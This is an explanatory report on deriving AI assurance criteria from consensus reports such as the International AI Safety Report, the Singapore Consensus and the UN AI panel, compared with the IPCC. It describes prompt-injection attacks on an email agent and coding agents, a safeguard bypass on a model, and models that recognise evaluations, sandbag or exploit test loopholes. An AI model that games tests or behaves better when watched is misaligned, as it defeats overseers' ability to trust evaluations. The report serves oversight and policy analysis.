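# Scientific consensus reports as a source of AI assurance criteria

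## What an assurance criterion contains and what a consensus report provides

Assurance is the process of determining whether a system performs as intended, and of giving others grounds to believe it. Engineers have long practised it on aircraft and nuclear reactors, and governments now want it for general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide range of tasks. Typically, an official has a developer's test scores and must decide whether the system may be deployed. To do so, the official needs an assurance criterion, which is a rule for passing or failing a system. Few such rules exist for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time). International expert groups regularly publish assessments of the technology. The question is whether their work can produce assurance criteria, or only surveys of what researchers know and do not know.

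The *International AI Safety Report* sets out the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how developers and governments can manage those risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February 2026 with guidance from over 100 experts. The Singapore Consensus, which came out of meetings of scientists, companies and officials in 2025 and 2026, lists priorities for technical research on AI safety. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, issued a preliminary report in July 2026 to give member states a shared evidence base. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988, is the best-known precedent for all three.

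*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines assurance as the broader process of determining if a system performs as intended, which is the first half of the definition above. The second half matters to the official, who did not run the tests. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that, in the usual case, the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluation methods, and government experts mostly receive the data that developers choose to share.

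### The five parts of a criterion

A complete criterion specifies five things. The example in the right-hand column concerns an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as producing text) that handles a company's email. An attacker can use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an incoming message, to try to make the agent send out confidential files.

| Part | What it fixes | Example |
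|---|---|---|
| Property | What the system must or must not do, and in what configuration | The agent does not send confidential files to outsiders when a message contains hidden instructions |
| Test procedure | How testers set up, run and score the trials | 300 independent attacks on the agent as customers will use it, with a check of every outgoing file |
| Limit | The value that separates a pass from a fail | A leak in no more than 1% of attacks |
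| Confidence required | How strongly the evidence must support the claim | 95% |
| Consequence of failing | What happens next, and who must act | No release until the developer has fixed the fault and testers have run a new set of attacks |

The configuration belongs in the first row because the same model can be harmless in a chat window and dangerous with access to a file store. The UN panel holds that the unit of evaluation must be the deployed system, including its tools, environment and users. For the second row, Casper and Mindermann say an evaluation report should record, among other things, the system version, the environment, the task, the criteria for success and the elicitation procedure (the method testers used to draw the behaviour out). A second team cannot repeat the test without these details.

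A US government decision in June 2026 illustrates what can happen when nobody has settled these things beforehand. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a critical commentary, the decision rested on no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous to release. The trigger was a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, in a post quoted in Alberto's *Fable is Back*.

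That answer is an argument about the limit. The government was apparently worried about what an unapproved user could get from Fable 5, while Anthropic compared the same behaviour with what a user could already get elsewhere. Either baseline is defensible, and a criterion would have specified one before the dispute began. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the behaviour described in the Amazon report. Shortly before, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 could return within days* had described both Anthropic and OpenAI as pushing for a legally defined review process to replace case-by-case decisions.

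### Zero failures in 300 trials

Suppose the testers run their 300 attacks on the email agent and it leaks nothing. The true leak rate may still be above zero, since a rare failure can easily fail to turn up in 300 attempts. Call the true rate p. If the trials are independent, the probability of a clean run of n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

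(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 300 trials the bound is about 1%, meaning that an agent that leaked more often would have less than a 5% chance of facing all 300 attacks without a leak. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million, which makes direct counting impractical for rare and catastrophic harms. Thresholds for those harms therefore often use a measurable stand-in, such as a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities, and this requires a separate argument that the score tracks the harm.

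Drug safety specialists call this calculation the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* reports that they use it, under regulatory requirements, to estimate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in trials. Regulatory guidance also favours the rule for assigning a frequency to side effects found only after a drug is on sale, although the result can overstate how common they are. Its appeal is presumably that every company computes the same figure from the same data.

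The remaining parts of the criterion also affect the result. At 99% confidence the numerator rises from 3 to about 4.6, so 300 clean trials support a bound of only 1.5%, and the testers need about 460 to get back to 1%. A single leak in 300 trials raises the 95% bound to roughly 1.6%, and the agent fails. A rule on retesting has to be set before the first trial, because repeated attempts raise the chance of a pass. An agent with a true leak rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of a clean run of 300, but if its developer can keep running fresh batches and submit the first clean one, the chance of a pass reaches about one half by the fourteenth batch.

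Statistics supplies a procedure and a bound, but it cannot settle whether a 1% leak rate is tolerable. If customers' agents face a million such attacks in a year, a 1% rate means 10,000 leaks and a 0.1% rate means 1,000. Many people would mind 1,000 leaked medical records, but few would mind even 10,000 leaked seating plans. Choosing a tolerable rate means weighing harm to some people against benefit to others, so it depends on values as well as evidence. The 95% confidence level is also a choice, though people tend to overlook this because it is conventional.

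The bound also depends on how independent the trials are and how accurately they are scored. If the 300 attacks are ten rewordings each of 30 ideas, the test may contain little more information than 30 independent trials, and the bound is then nearer 10%. If the check on outgoing files catches only half the leaks, the bound doubles to 2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on medical evidence, warns against reading "zero events detected" as proof that a treatment does no harm, and recommends asking how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long.

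Representative trials are harder to arrange for AI than for most drugs, because some users look for the system's failures. Casper and Mindermann cite a competition in which participants found over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. An attacker who finds a message that works will send it again, so the average leak rate over a sample of attacks may be a poor estimate of the rate in use, however carefully the testers drew the sample.

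Another assumption is that the system behaves the same when tested as when deployed. Unlike drugs, some AI models can detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Casper and Mindermann describe a case in which the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked on being under evaluation. Apollo concluded that its own tests could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment, meaning whether it follows its developers' intentions.

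An agent that leaked in 5% of attacks, in both tests and real use, would get through 300 trials without a leak about once in five million attempts. An agent that leaked just as often in real use but recognised every test and behaved well in it would pass every time. Running 3,000 trials instead of 300 would not help. The testers would need separate evidence that the agent cannot tell tests from real use, or that it behaves the same in both even when it can.

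### Four kinds of output from an expert process

An expert group that wants to help the official can deliver four kinds of output, ordered here by how much of the criterion each leaves for others to supply.

- A list of open questions, or research agenda, records what still needs work. Casper and Mindermann include in theirs the development of practical thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities pose unacceptable risk in a given use. The official learns from this that the limit is missing.
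- A finding states what the existing evidence supports, ideally with a note of how firmly. Casper and Mindermann also offer one of these: current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.
- An agreed method tells testers how to measure a property and how to compute the result. The rule of three is a small one.
- A recommended limit proposes the value at which a system should fail, for instance a leak in more than 0.1% of attacks, at 95% confidence.

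One document can contain several of these, and the wording does not always show which is which. A sentence with "should" in it may only state a finding about good practice. Two checks are more reliable than the verb. The text contains an agreed method if two laboratories working only from the text would run the same test and compute the same kind of result. It contains a limit if an official could use that result to pass or fail the system without having to pick a number. By these checks, the advice on what an evaluation report should record is only part of a method, because it makes tests easier to repeat but does not specify any test.

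Findings need particular care because they can sound like verdicts. When the United Nations (2026) announced the panel's preliminary report, it quoted the co-chair Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, as saying that science currently cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. An official could accept this and still not know what to do with the email agent. One official might refuse all releases until a guarantee exists, and another might allow them all because no product comes with such a guarantee, but each would be adding their own limit. The finding still affects the decision. If tests cannot rule out a capability, the official has reason to discount a clean result and perhaps to ask for other evidence, such as monitoring after release.

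Groups need not follow this order. Experts can recommend a limit on a property that nobody yet knows how to measure, and they can agree on a method while disagreeing about where to set the limit. A consensus assessment is a report in which a mandated group of experts states what the existing evidence supports and how firmly, so by definition it consists of findings. Whether it goes further depends on the group's mandate and the available science.

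Even a recommended limit is only advice until someone with the authority to do so, such as a legislature or a regulator acting under a statute, adopts it as a legal criterion and sets the consequence of failing to meet it. Without that step, the thresholds that matter most in practice are the ones frontier developers write for themselves, which officials cannot enforce if a developer is free to change them when its models reach them. According to the UN panel, leading developers have begun to restrict the deployment of models that exceed such thresholds, but they define the thresholds internally, without standardised evaluation or external verification. Casper and Mindermann add that some companies have recently revised their safety frameworks when their models crossed earlier thresholds or when regulations took effect.

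## Mandates and procedures of the AI panels compared with the IPCC

According to an IPCC factsheet, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC. The "panel" in its name consists of governments, which decide what the reports cover and approve the most widely read part of them, while scientists do the writing. The members of the UN's AI panel are scientists, and governments have no say over the text of its reports.

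### How the IPCC makes a report

A main assessment report goes through five steps.

1. Governments agree on the topic and approve an outline. Merner and Dahl (2024), in *Inside the IPCC 61st Plenary Meeting*, describe a session in Sofia where delegates had to approve outlines for a report on cities and another on short-lived climate pollutants, and to agree on publication dates for the next three main reports.
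2. Scientists write a first draft from the published literature, and other experts review it.
3. The authors revise the draft and add a first version of the Summary for Policymakers. Experts and governments comment on both at the same time.
4. The authors write a final draft, and governments send written comments on the Summary.
5. Government delegates meet, approve the Summary line by line and accept the chapters beneath it.

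IPCC authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and answers. The Sixth Assessment Report received 206,478 comments, according to the IPCC (2024), fewer than 14,000 of them in the final government round. A new synthesis appears every five to seven years, according to *The IPCC*, an explainer from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), a US advocacy group.

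The IPCC (2024) distinguishes two levels of endorsement in its factsheet on approval, which outsiders often confuse. *Approval* applies to the Summary and means that governments have discussed and agreed each line in consultation with the scientists who drafted it. *Acceptance* applies to the full report and means that governments acknowledge that the chapters give a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, but do not go through the wording. Delegates can therefore soften or delete a sentence in the Summary, while the scientists are in the room to make sure that what remains agrees with the chapters.

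EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, citing the journalist Ajit Niranjan, reports for example that Finland wanted the Summary of the latest synthesis to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line was left out. Such deletions matter because few people read the chapters. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly chapter on this final stage, describes how sentences from the Summary end up in ministers' speeches, media coverage and negotiations.

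The final text recommends no policy. The IPCC (2010) describes its goal as information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its governing principles call for neutrality on policy but allow authors to deal objectively with factors that bear on particular policies. Under this rule, authors could not write that an email agent should leak files in no more than 0.1% of attacks, but they could write that a government that wants that limit, at 95% confidence, will need about 3,000 trials without a leak. They could also estimate the harm to expect at 0.1% and at 1%. An official would still have to choose the limit, but would have a good idea of what each choice involves.

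Although the IPCC is barred from prescribing policy, it publishes agreed methods as well as findings. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, its Methodology Reports give countries practical guidelines for compiling their greenhouse gas inventories.

### Calibrated language for confidence and likelihood

An assessment has to convey how firmly the evidence supports each finding. The IPCC does this with a fixed vocabulary that has two scales. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out this vocabulary for authors in all IPCC working groups.

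*Likelihood* is a probability. In the version that GreenFacts reproduces, "virtually certain" means 99–100%, "very likely" 90–100%, "likely" 66–100%, "about as likely as not" 33–66% and "unlikely" 0–33%. The top three ranges all extend to 100%, so "likely" means at least 66%, and an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely".

*Confidence* is a judgement about the evidence behind a finding, on five levels from very low to very high. According to the IPCC guidance, it is based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of that evidence. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence generally rises with both, but no formula converts the two ratings into a confidence level, and two author teams could reasonably choose different levels.

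This sense of "confidence" differs from the 95% in the example of the email agent. If 300 trials produce no leaks, the leak rate is below about 1% at 95% confidence, but that figure accounts only for sampling error. If the testers suspect that the agent recognises tests, an author using the IPCC's vocabulary could report the same bound with low confidence. A legislature that borrowed both scales could require a statistical bound and a minimum quality of evidence, which would stop a developer from making up for a poor test by running more trials.

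The likelihood terms would need more precise boundaries before they could be used in a statute. changingclimate.ca's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, from an assessment that uses the IPCC's scales, describes the categories as having "fuzzy boundaries". Scientists can work with that imprecision, but a developer whose system comes out at 65% or 67% will want to know which category it falls into.

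### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, initiated the International AI Safety Report to give themselves an evidence base on general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team of over 30 people has full discretion over the content and that the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility for it. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations.

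The advisory panel gives technical feedback only, and the writers incorporate it "where appropriate". A government's nominee can ask for a sentence to be removed, as Saudi Arabia did at the IPCC, but the writers can refuse. In return, governments do not have to endorse the report, which carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair or of any government that supported it. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, and the advisory panel endorses no regulatory approach.

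The UK has remained involved since Bletchley. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, and the British Crown owns the copyright.

The advisory panel for the 2026 edition included nominees of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The Singapore Consensus says 33 governments supported the 2025 edition. The drop may be smaller than it looks, because the 33 may include some organisations, and counting the three organisations on the 2026 panel would bring its total to 32. The 2026 list omits the United States without explanation. Washington has publicly objected to the UN panel, but that is a different body and the same reasons may not apply. Americans still took part as individuals. Many of the writers work at US universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the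 draft.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore convened the first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in April 2025 and the second on 18–19 May 2026, and each led to a report. The 2026 report has three lead writers and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its 14-member steering committee consists mostly of academics and researchers, but includes an official of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-led body. Staff of the Authority also served on the secretariat, alongside staff of two non-profits, Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute.

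The organisers circulated a draft to participants and took their comments in writing and in person. Contributors spoke for themselves, not their employers, so listing someone from OpenAI or the EU AI Office does not commit either organisation to the document's contents. Casper and Mindermann call the outcome a scientific consensus on technical research priorities and "not a policy document".

There is little information on how the group settled disagreements. In their executive summary, Casper and Mindermann welcome "a high level of expert agreement" across companies, countries and institutions, but they report no vote, consensus threshold or minority view. Disagreement was perhaps easy to accommodate. They say that agreeing on where research effort should go puts each party at little or no competitive disadvantage. A list of priorities can also always take one more item, so someone who thinks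 biological risk matters most can accept a list that also covers child safety. A limit is harder to agree on because the group must choose a single pass mark, such as 1% or 0.1%, and the losing side may have to delay a product.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution A/RES/79/325, created a panel of 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The Secretary-General chose the nominees from over 2,600 applicants in more than 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

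The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive" report a year on non-military AI, and it may add thematic briefs. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of governments and other parties. Governments can discuss the findings there but cannot amend them, because the findings need no UN review or approval. The United Nations says the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

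The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity each have a plenary of member states that sets the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest and on approving reports. The UN's AI panel has no such plenary. *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke for the Council on Foreign Relations, traces this to the negotiations. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI. The bloc wanted governments to have a limited way to guide the panel's administration, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, and the resolution they passed does not explain how the panel should set its own rules.

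States still have some influence. They appoint the members, and the General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a review in 2027. The first members serve until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington office, so the review will take place well before their terms end.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and over 60 meetings online. The UN had announced in its FAQ that the panel's inaugural annual report would come out in July. It now expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. According to the *Preliminary Report*'s web page, the Dialogue that will receive the next report will take place in May 2027.

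In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI claims a "broad consensus" among its members, none of whom has to endorse every point. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. They want the panel to state what counts as consensus, present competing positions side by side, and adopt calibrated language like the IPCC's. This matters to regulators because "broad consensus" could mean that two members doubted a finding or that twelve did, and a company contesting a decision in court would ask how many.

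| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | Singapore Consensus | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions | Member governments | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | Singapore, as convener | UN General Assembly |
| Who writes | Scientists, who answer every review comment | Independent team of over 30, under the Chair | Three lead writers, with over 100 contributors | The 40 members |
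| Who approves | Governments, line by line for the Summary | The Chair and writers | No sign-off by states; contributors act as individuals | The members, by broad consensus |
| How often | Every five to seven years | Editions in 2025 and 2026 | Editions in 2025 and 2026 | Yearly, with the first full report due in 2027 |
| What it may recommend | No policy, but it issues methods for inventories | No policy | Research priorities | No policy |

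### How far the "IPCC for AI" label fits

People have called more than one of these bodies an "IPCC for AI". The description fits the UN panel best, because the panel has a UN mandate, a global membership and nearly the same rule on policy as the IPCC. But it lacks the word-by-word government approval that gives the IPCC's Summary its political weight. A government that has approved a sentence this way will find it awkward to dispute that sentence at the next negotiation. Approval creates no legal duty to act, but it gives countries with opposed interests a common starting point.

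The AI panels have no equivalent of the IPCC's line-by-line approval by governments. According to the Inquirer, a US representative has already said that the country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained that the selection of the UN panel had not been transparent. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, so a US refusal to accept the findings would matter more than a refusal by most other countries. Line-by-line approval might not have won US support, but it would have given US delegates a chance to contest particular sentences before publication.

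However, the IPCC's procedures are slow. The UN panel cites one study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, a six-year cycle would span ten to eighteen doublings, and statements about what AI agents cannot do would be out of date by the time delegates approved them. A yearly report has the same problem to a lesser degree, since systems could handle tasks three to eight times as long by the next edition.

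Governments are only part of the reason the IPCC is slow. Writing two full drafts and answering tens of thousands of comments presumably takes much of the time. The UN panel saved time on outside review as well as on state approval, and its members describe the preliminary report as a basis for wider consultation with external experts, which is still to come. Oweke adds that the thematic briefs, the panel's quickest product, undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

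The AI bodies also share people. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Three other members of that committee, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, are senior advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, as are two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf. Stephen Casper helped to write one report and was a lead writer of another. Some overlap is inevitable in a small field, but it means that the same statement in all three documents represents fewer than three independent opinions.

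For deriving assurance criteria, the AI panels' lack of measurement methods may matter more than their lack of line-by-line government approval. Such approval makes a finding harder to dispute but does not add a limit that could serve as a criterion. The IPCC's Methodology Reports give countries measurement methods, and none of the AI bodies has a standing task to do the same. The UN panel's mandate is to synthesise and analyse existing research. It could probably compare existing test methods in a thematic brief, and it already plans a brief on AI governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness, but devising a new test would be hard to justify under the wording of the resolution.

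### Industry participants

Tucker and colleagues call line-by-line approval the IPCC's sharpest independence problem, because it lets states filter an assessment that affects their interests. For the AI bodies, the corresponding worry is company influence. The Council on Foreign Relations counts four of the UN panel's 40 members as having their main jobs at large US technology firms, some of which are accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the Singapore Consensus. Companies are less involved in the *International AI Safety Report*. They review the draft, but nobody on the writing team lists a frontier developer as their affiliation.

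An employee of a technology firm could bias a report without saying anything false, by steering attention towards problems that their employer knows how to solve or by describing a test as impractical when it is only expensive. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments disagreed over the UN panel's independence from states but widely agreed that it needed protection from big technology firms.

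Removing company staff would solve only part of the problem, because independent data is scarce and much of the evidence also comes from the companies. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but bases many of its claims about capabilities on results from developers or people close to them.

The usual argument for including company experts is that the companies hold the knowledge. The UN panel reports that computing infrastructure, evaluation expertise and data are concentrated where AI is built, and that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A panel without people who have run such assessments could easily recommend a test that is impossible to carry out or that any developer would know how to game.

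This reply is stronger for some parts of a criterion than for others. Engineers who build email agents know which configurations customers use and which attacks tend to work, so they can improve the test procedure. They have no special insight into how many leaked medical records the public should tolerate, and a strict limit would burden their employers. It would therefore make sense to use their evidence on methods but exclude them from choosing the limit. None of the three bodies currently chooses limits, so the objection is less pressing than it would be if a mandate expanded to include that choice.

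Tucker and colleagues compare how other bodies handle experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports, and a standing IPCC committee reviews declarations in confidence. The UN panel's members must also declare their interests, but the preliminary report came without individual declarations, and it named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. The critics stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture. Without individual declarations, however, a regulator can look up a member's employer but not whether the member holds shares in a company whose models the report assesses.

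## What the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel say about testing AI systems

None of the panels has a mandate to set limits, but an official could still search their reports for the other parts of a criterion. The obvious place to start is the risk management chapter of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. In it, Bengio and colleagues describe current practices and discuss the available evidence on how well they work. They sort the practices into four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

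### Evaluations, thresholds, safety cases and safeguards

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Bengio and colleagues catalogue several kinds. A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of tasks so that their scores can be compared. In red-teaming, people or automated systems simulate attacks to find weaknesses. Outside red teams often have limited access to the system, though they can notice things that a company's own staff miss. Field-testing examines how a system performs in a real operating environment. An official could use the catalogue to decide which kinds of test to ask for, but its entries are only a few sentences long and don't give enough detail for two laboratories to run the same test.

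Risk thresholds come closest to the missing limit. Bengio and colleagues define them as quantitative or qualitative limits that separate acceptable from unacceptable risk and trigger a specific action when a system exceeds them. This definition would suit a statute, but they give no values for the thresholds. Companies often set their risk tolerance implicitly, through their policies and practices, and the acceptable level may vary between regions with different institutions and cultures.

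Some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Anthropic defended Fable 5 this way. The drawback is that total risk can grow even if every release passes. If each new model is allowed to raise the risk by up to 5% over the last one, ten releases can raise it by 63%.

Other thresholds estimate a model's risk from the computing power used to train it. Bengio and colleagues warn that this measure may be becoming less useful, because developers can now improve a model's performance by giving it more computing power when it answers. A model below the threshold could then be more capable than one above it.

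Bengio and colleagues also list safety cases, in which a developer uses evidence to argue, step by step, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. For the email agent, the developer might argue that it leaks in fewer than 1% of attacks and that the test attacks resemble those its customers face, with evidence for both claims. This makes assumptions visible that a score alone would hide, but someone else still has to set the limit for what counts as acceptable. Researchers have begun to explore safety cases for frontier AI, and some developers mention them in their safety frameworks.

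Bengio and colleagues report progress on technical safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Attackers now find it harder to get harmful outputs, but they sometimes still succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Layering several safeguards makes a system more robust. Suppose each of three safeguards stops 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they all miss the same attacks, one in ten does. Bengio and colleagues also note that separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways and may share vulnerabilities. A developer who uses one language model to check another should therefore test the two together instead of multiplying their failure rates.

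The International AI Safety Report finds only limited evidence that risk management practices in general work in the real world. Few organisations report incidents or monitor systems in a way that would show how much the practices reduce risk or how consistently developers follow them. An official could order a developer to red-team a model and check that the developer had done so, without knowing how much safer the model had become.

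### The gap between test results and behaviour in use

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that a system's performance on tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. Benchmarks often overstate practical usefulness because they leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. A system may answer expert-level science questions but fail to recover from a basic error in a longer piece of work.

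The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives several reasons why test scores can mislead. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test during training. Tests also become less useful as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level scientific reasoning, the best models rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%, so the test can hardly distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. An official who tied a limit to such a test would soon have to replace it. The language of the test also affects the results, because models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English.

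One of the panel's examples shows a weakness in the rule of three. An AI model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, in code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. By the rule of three, five million trials without a failure would put the failure rate below one in a million at 95% confidence. That bound may well have been correct for the kinds of input the tools generated, but it does not apply to an attacker who searches for the rare input that triggers the flaw.

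Test results are easier to use when a system does badly. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), whom the UN panel cites, studied attacks that hide instructions in material read by widely used coding agents, much as in the email example. The attacks made the agents run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. A more realistic test might produce a lower figure, but it would have to be 84 times lower to reach 1%. An official can therefore fail the worst of these agents without deciding whether the limit should be 1% or 0.1%.

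### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness widens the gap between test results and behaviour in use, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations, for instance by scoring well without doing the task as intended.

The UN panel raises the possibility that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, either because a person instructed it to or unprompted. An official therefore has to consider both tampering by the developer and behaviour that emerged in training. The panel's sources for these claims are Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, and van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), *AI Sandbagging*.

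A short calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that the official, before any test, sees a 10% chance that the email agent is unsafe, meaning that it leaks in 1% of attacks in real use, and a 90% chance that it never leaks. Let q be the probability that an unsafe agent recognises the tests and behaves well throughout. An unsafe agent that does not recognise them has about a 5% chance of a clean run of 300, so the overall chance that an unsafe agent passes is

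P = q + 0.05(1 − q)

By Bayes' rule, the probability that an agent with a clean run is nevertheless unsafe is

0.1P / (0.1P + 0.9)

If q is zero, the clean run lowers the official's estimate from 10% to about 0.6%. If q is one half, the estimate falls only to 5.5%, and no number of further trials can bring it below about 5.3%. If q is one, the estimate stays at 10%. Given the finding that models now recognise tests more often, the official can infer that q has probably risen, but not how high it is.

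The UN panel describes some techniques that might help estimate it. Evaluators can read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out before answering, although this works only if the steps are legible and reflect how the model reached its answer. They can also train a classifier on the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) to predict, for example, whether the model is being honest. Outside evaluators of a closed model can do this only if the developer gives them deeper access than they usually have.

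Another option is to keep measuring a model after release, when real users are using it for real tasks. Developers can supply anonymised usage data for this, but they have no common standard for analysing it while protecting privacy. They see much less of how people use models that anyone can download.

### The evidence dilemma

Officials who know that the tests are imperfect still have to decide whether to act now or wait for better ones. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Legislation adds to the delay, since a major law typically takes years and the best systems improve from month to month.

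The UN panel puts more weight on the risk that waiting for evidence will leave it too late to make the decision. It still calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and lists better tests and monitoring after release among the possible responses.

The harm from releasing a system too soon depends partly on whether anyone can undo the release. If the email agent runs on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), nobody can recall them. Bengio and colleagues report this about open-weight models but don't recommend a policy based on it. An official could reasonably conclude that publishing weights should require stronger evidence, though how much stronger would again be a matter of judgement.

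### The UN panel on governance and reliability

The UN panel covers much of the same ground more briefly in its section on management, governance and reliability. It counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary commitments, and finds that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs. For the email agent, an input would be the hours testers spent on red-teaming, while the outcome of interest is the leak rate. The panel warns that governance without effective measurement may become symbolic.

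Human oversight is one of the panel's main examples. The panel reports that nobody has yet turned oversight into a measurable requirement, with concrete expectations about when a person should intervene and whether they can reverse what an agent has done. Having a human review every step does not automatically improve results. Elsewhere the panel says that systems must have explicit criteria for when an agent has to defer to a human, but it leaves others to write those criteria.

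It is more positive about AI systems built for a single task, which are easier to govern in high-stakes fields. AI for medical diagnosis, for example, fits within existing regulatory frameworks. A diagnostic tool has a narrow purpose, so testers can compare its answers with the correct diagnoses. Agents are the hardest to test. The panel calls verification, which it defines as assessing whether AI systems function as intended, an open challenge. It adds that tests of single agents cannot detect risks that emerge when several interact.

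Bengio's remark that science cannot guarantee against catastrophic harm comes from the press release. The fuller version in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) covers harm that AI causes on its own as well as harm by malicious users. The closest statement in the executive summary of the UN panel's report is narrower. It says science offers no guarantee that agents will obey their instructions, and it reports mounting evidence of disobedience.

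Neither statement implies the other. An agent can send out a file against instructions without causing a catastrophe, and a chatbot can help a malicious user while following every instruction it receives. The panel separately warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes, but "may lead to" is a different claim from "cannot guarantee against". A regulator relying on the panel's authority would do better to cite the report than the press release, which only quotes one of the co-chairs.

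### Changes between January 2025 and September 2026

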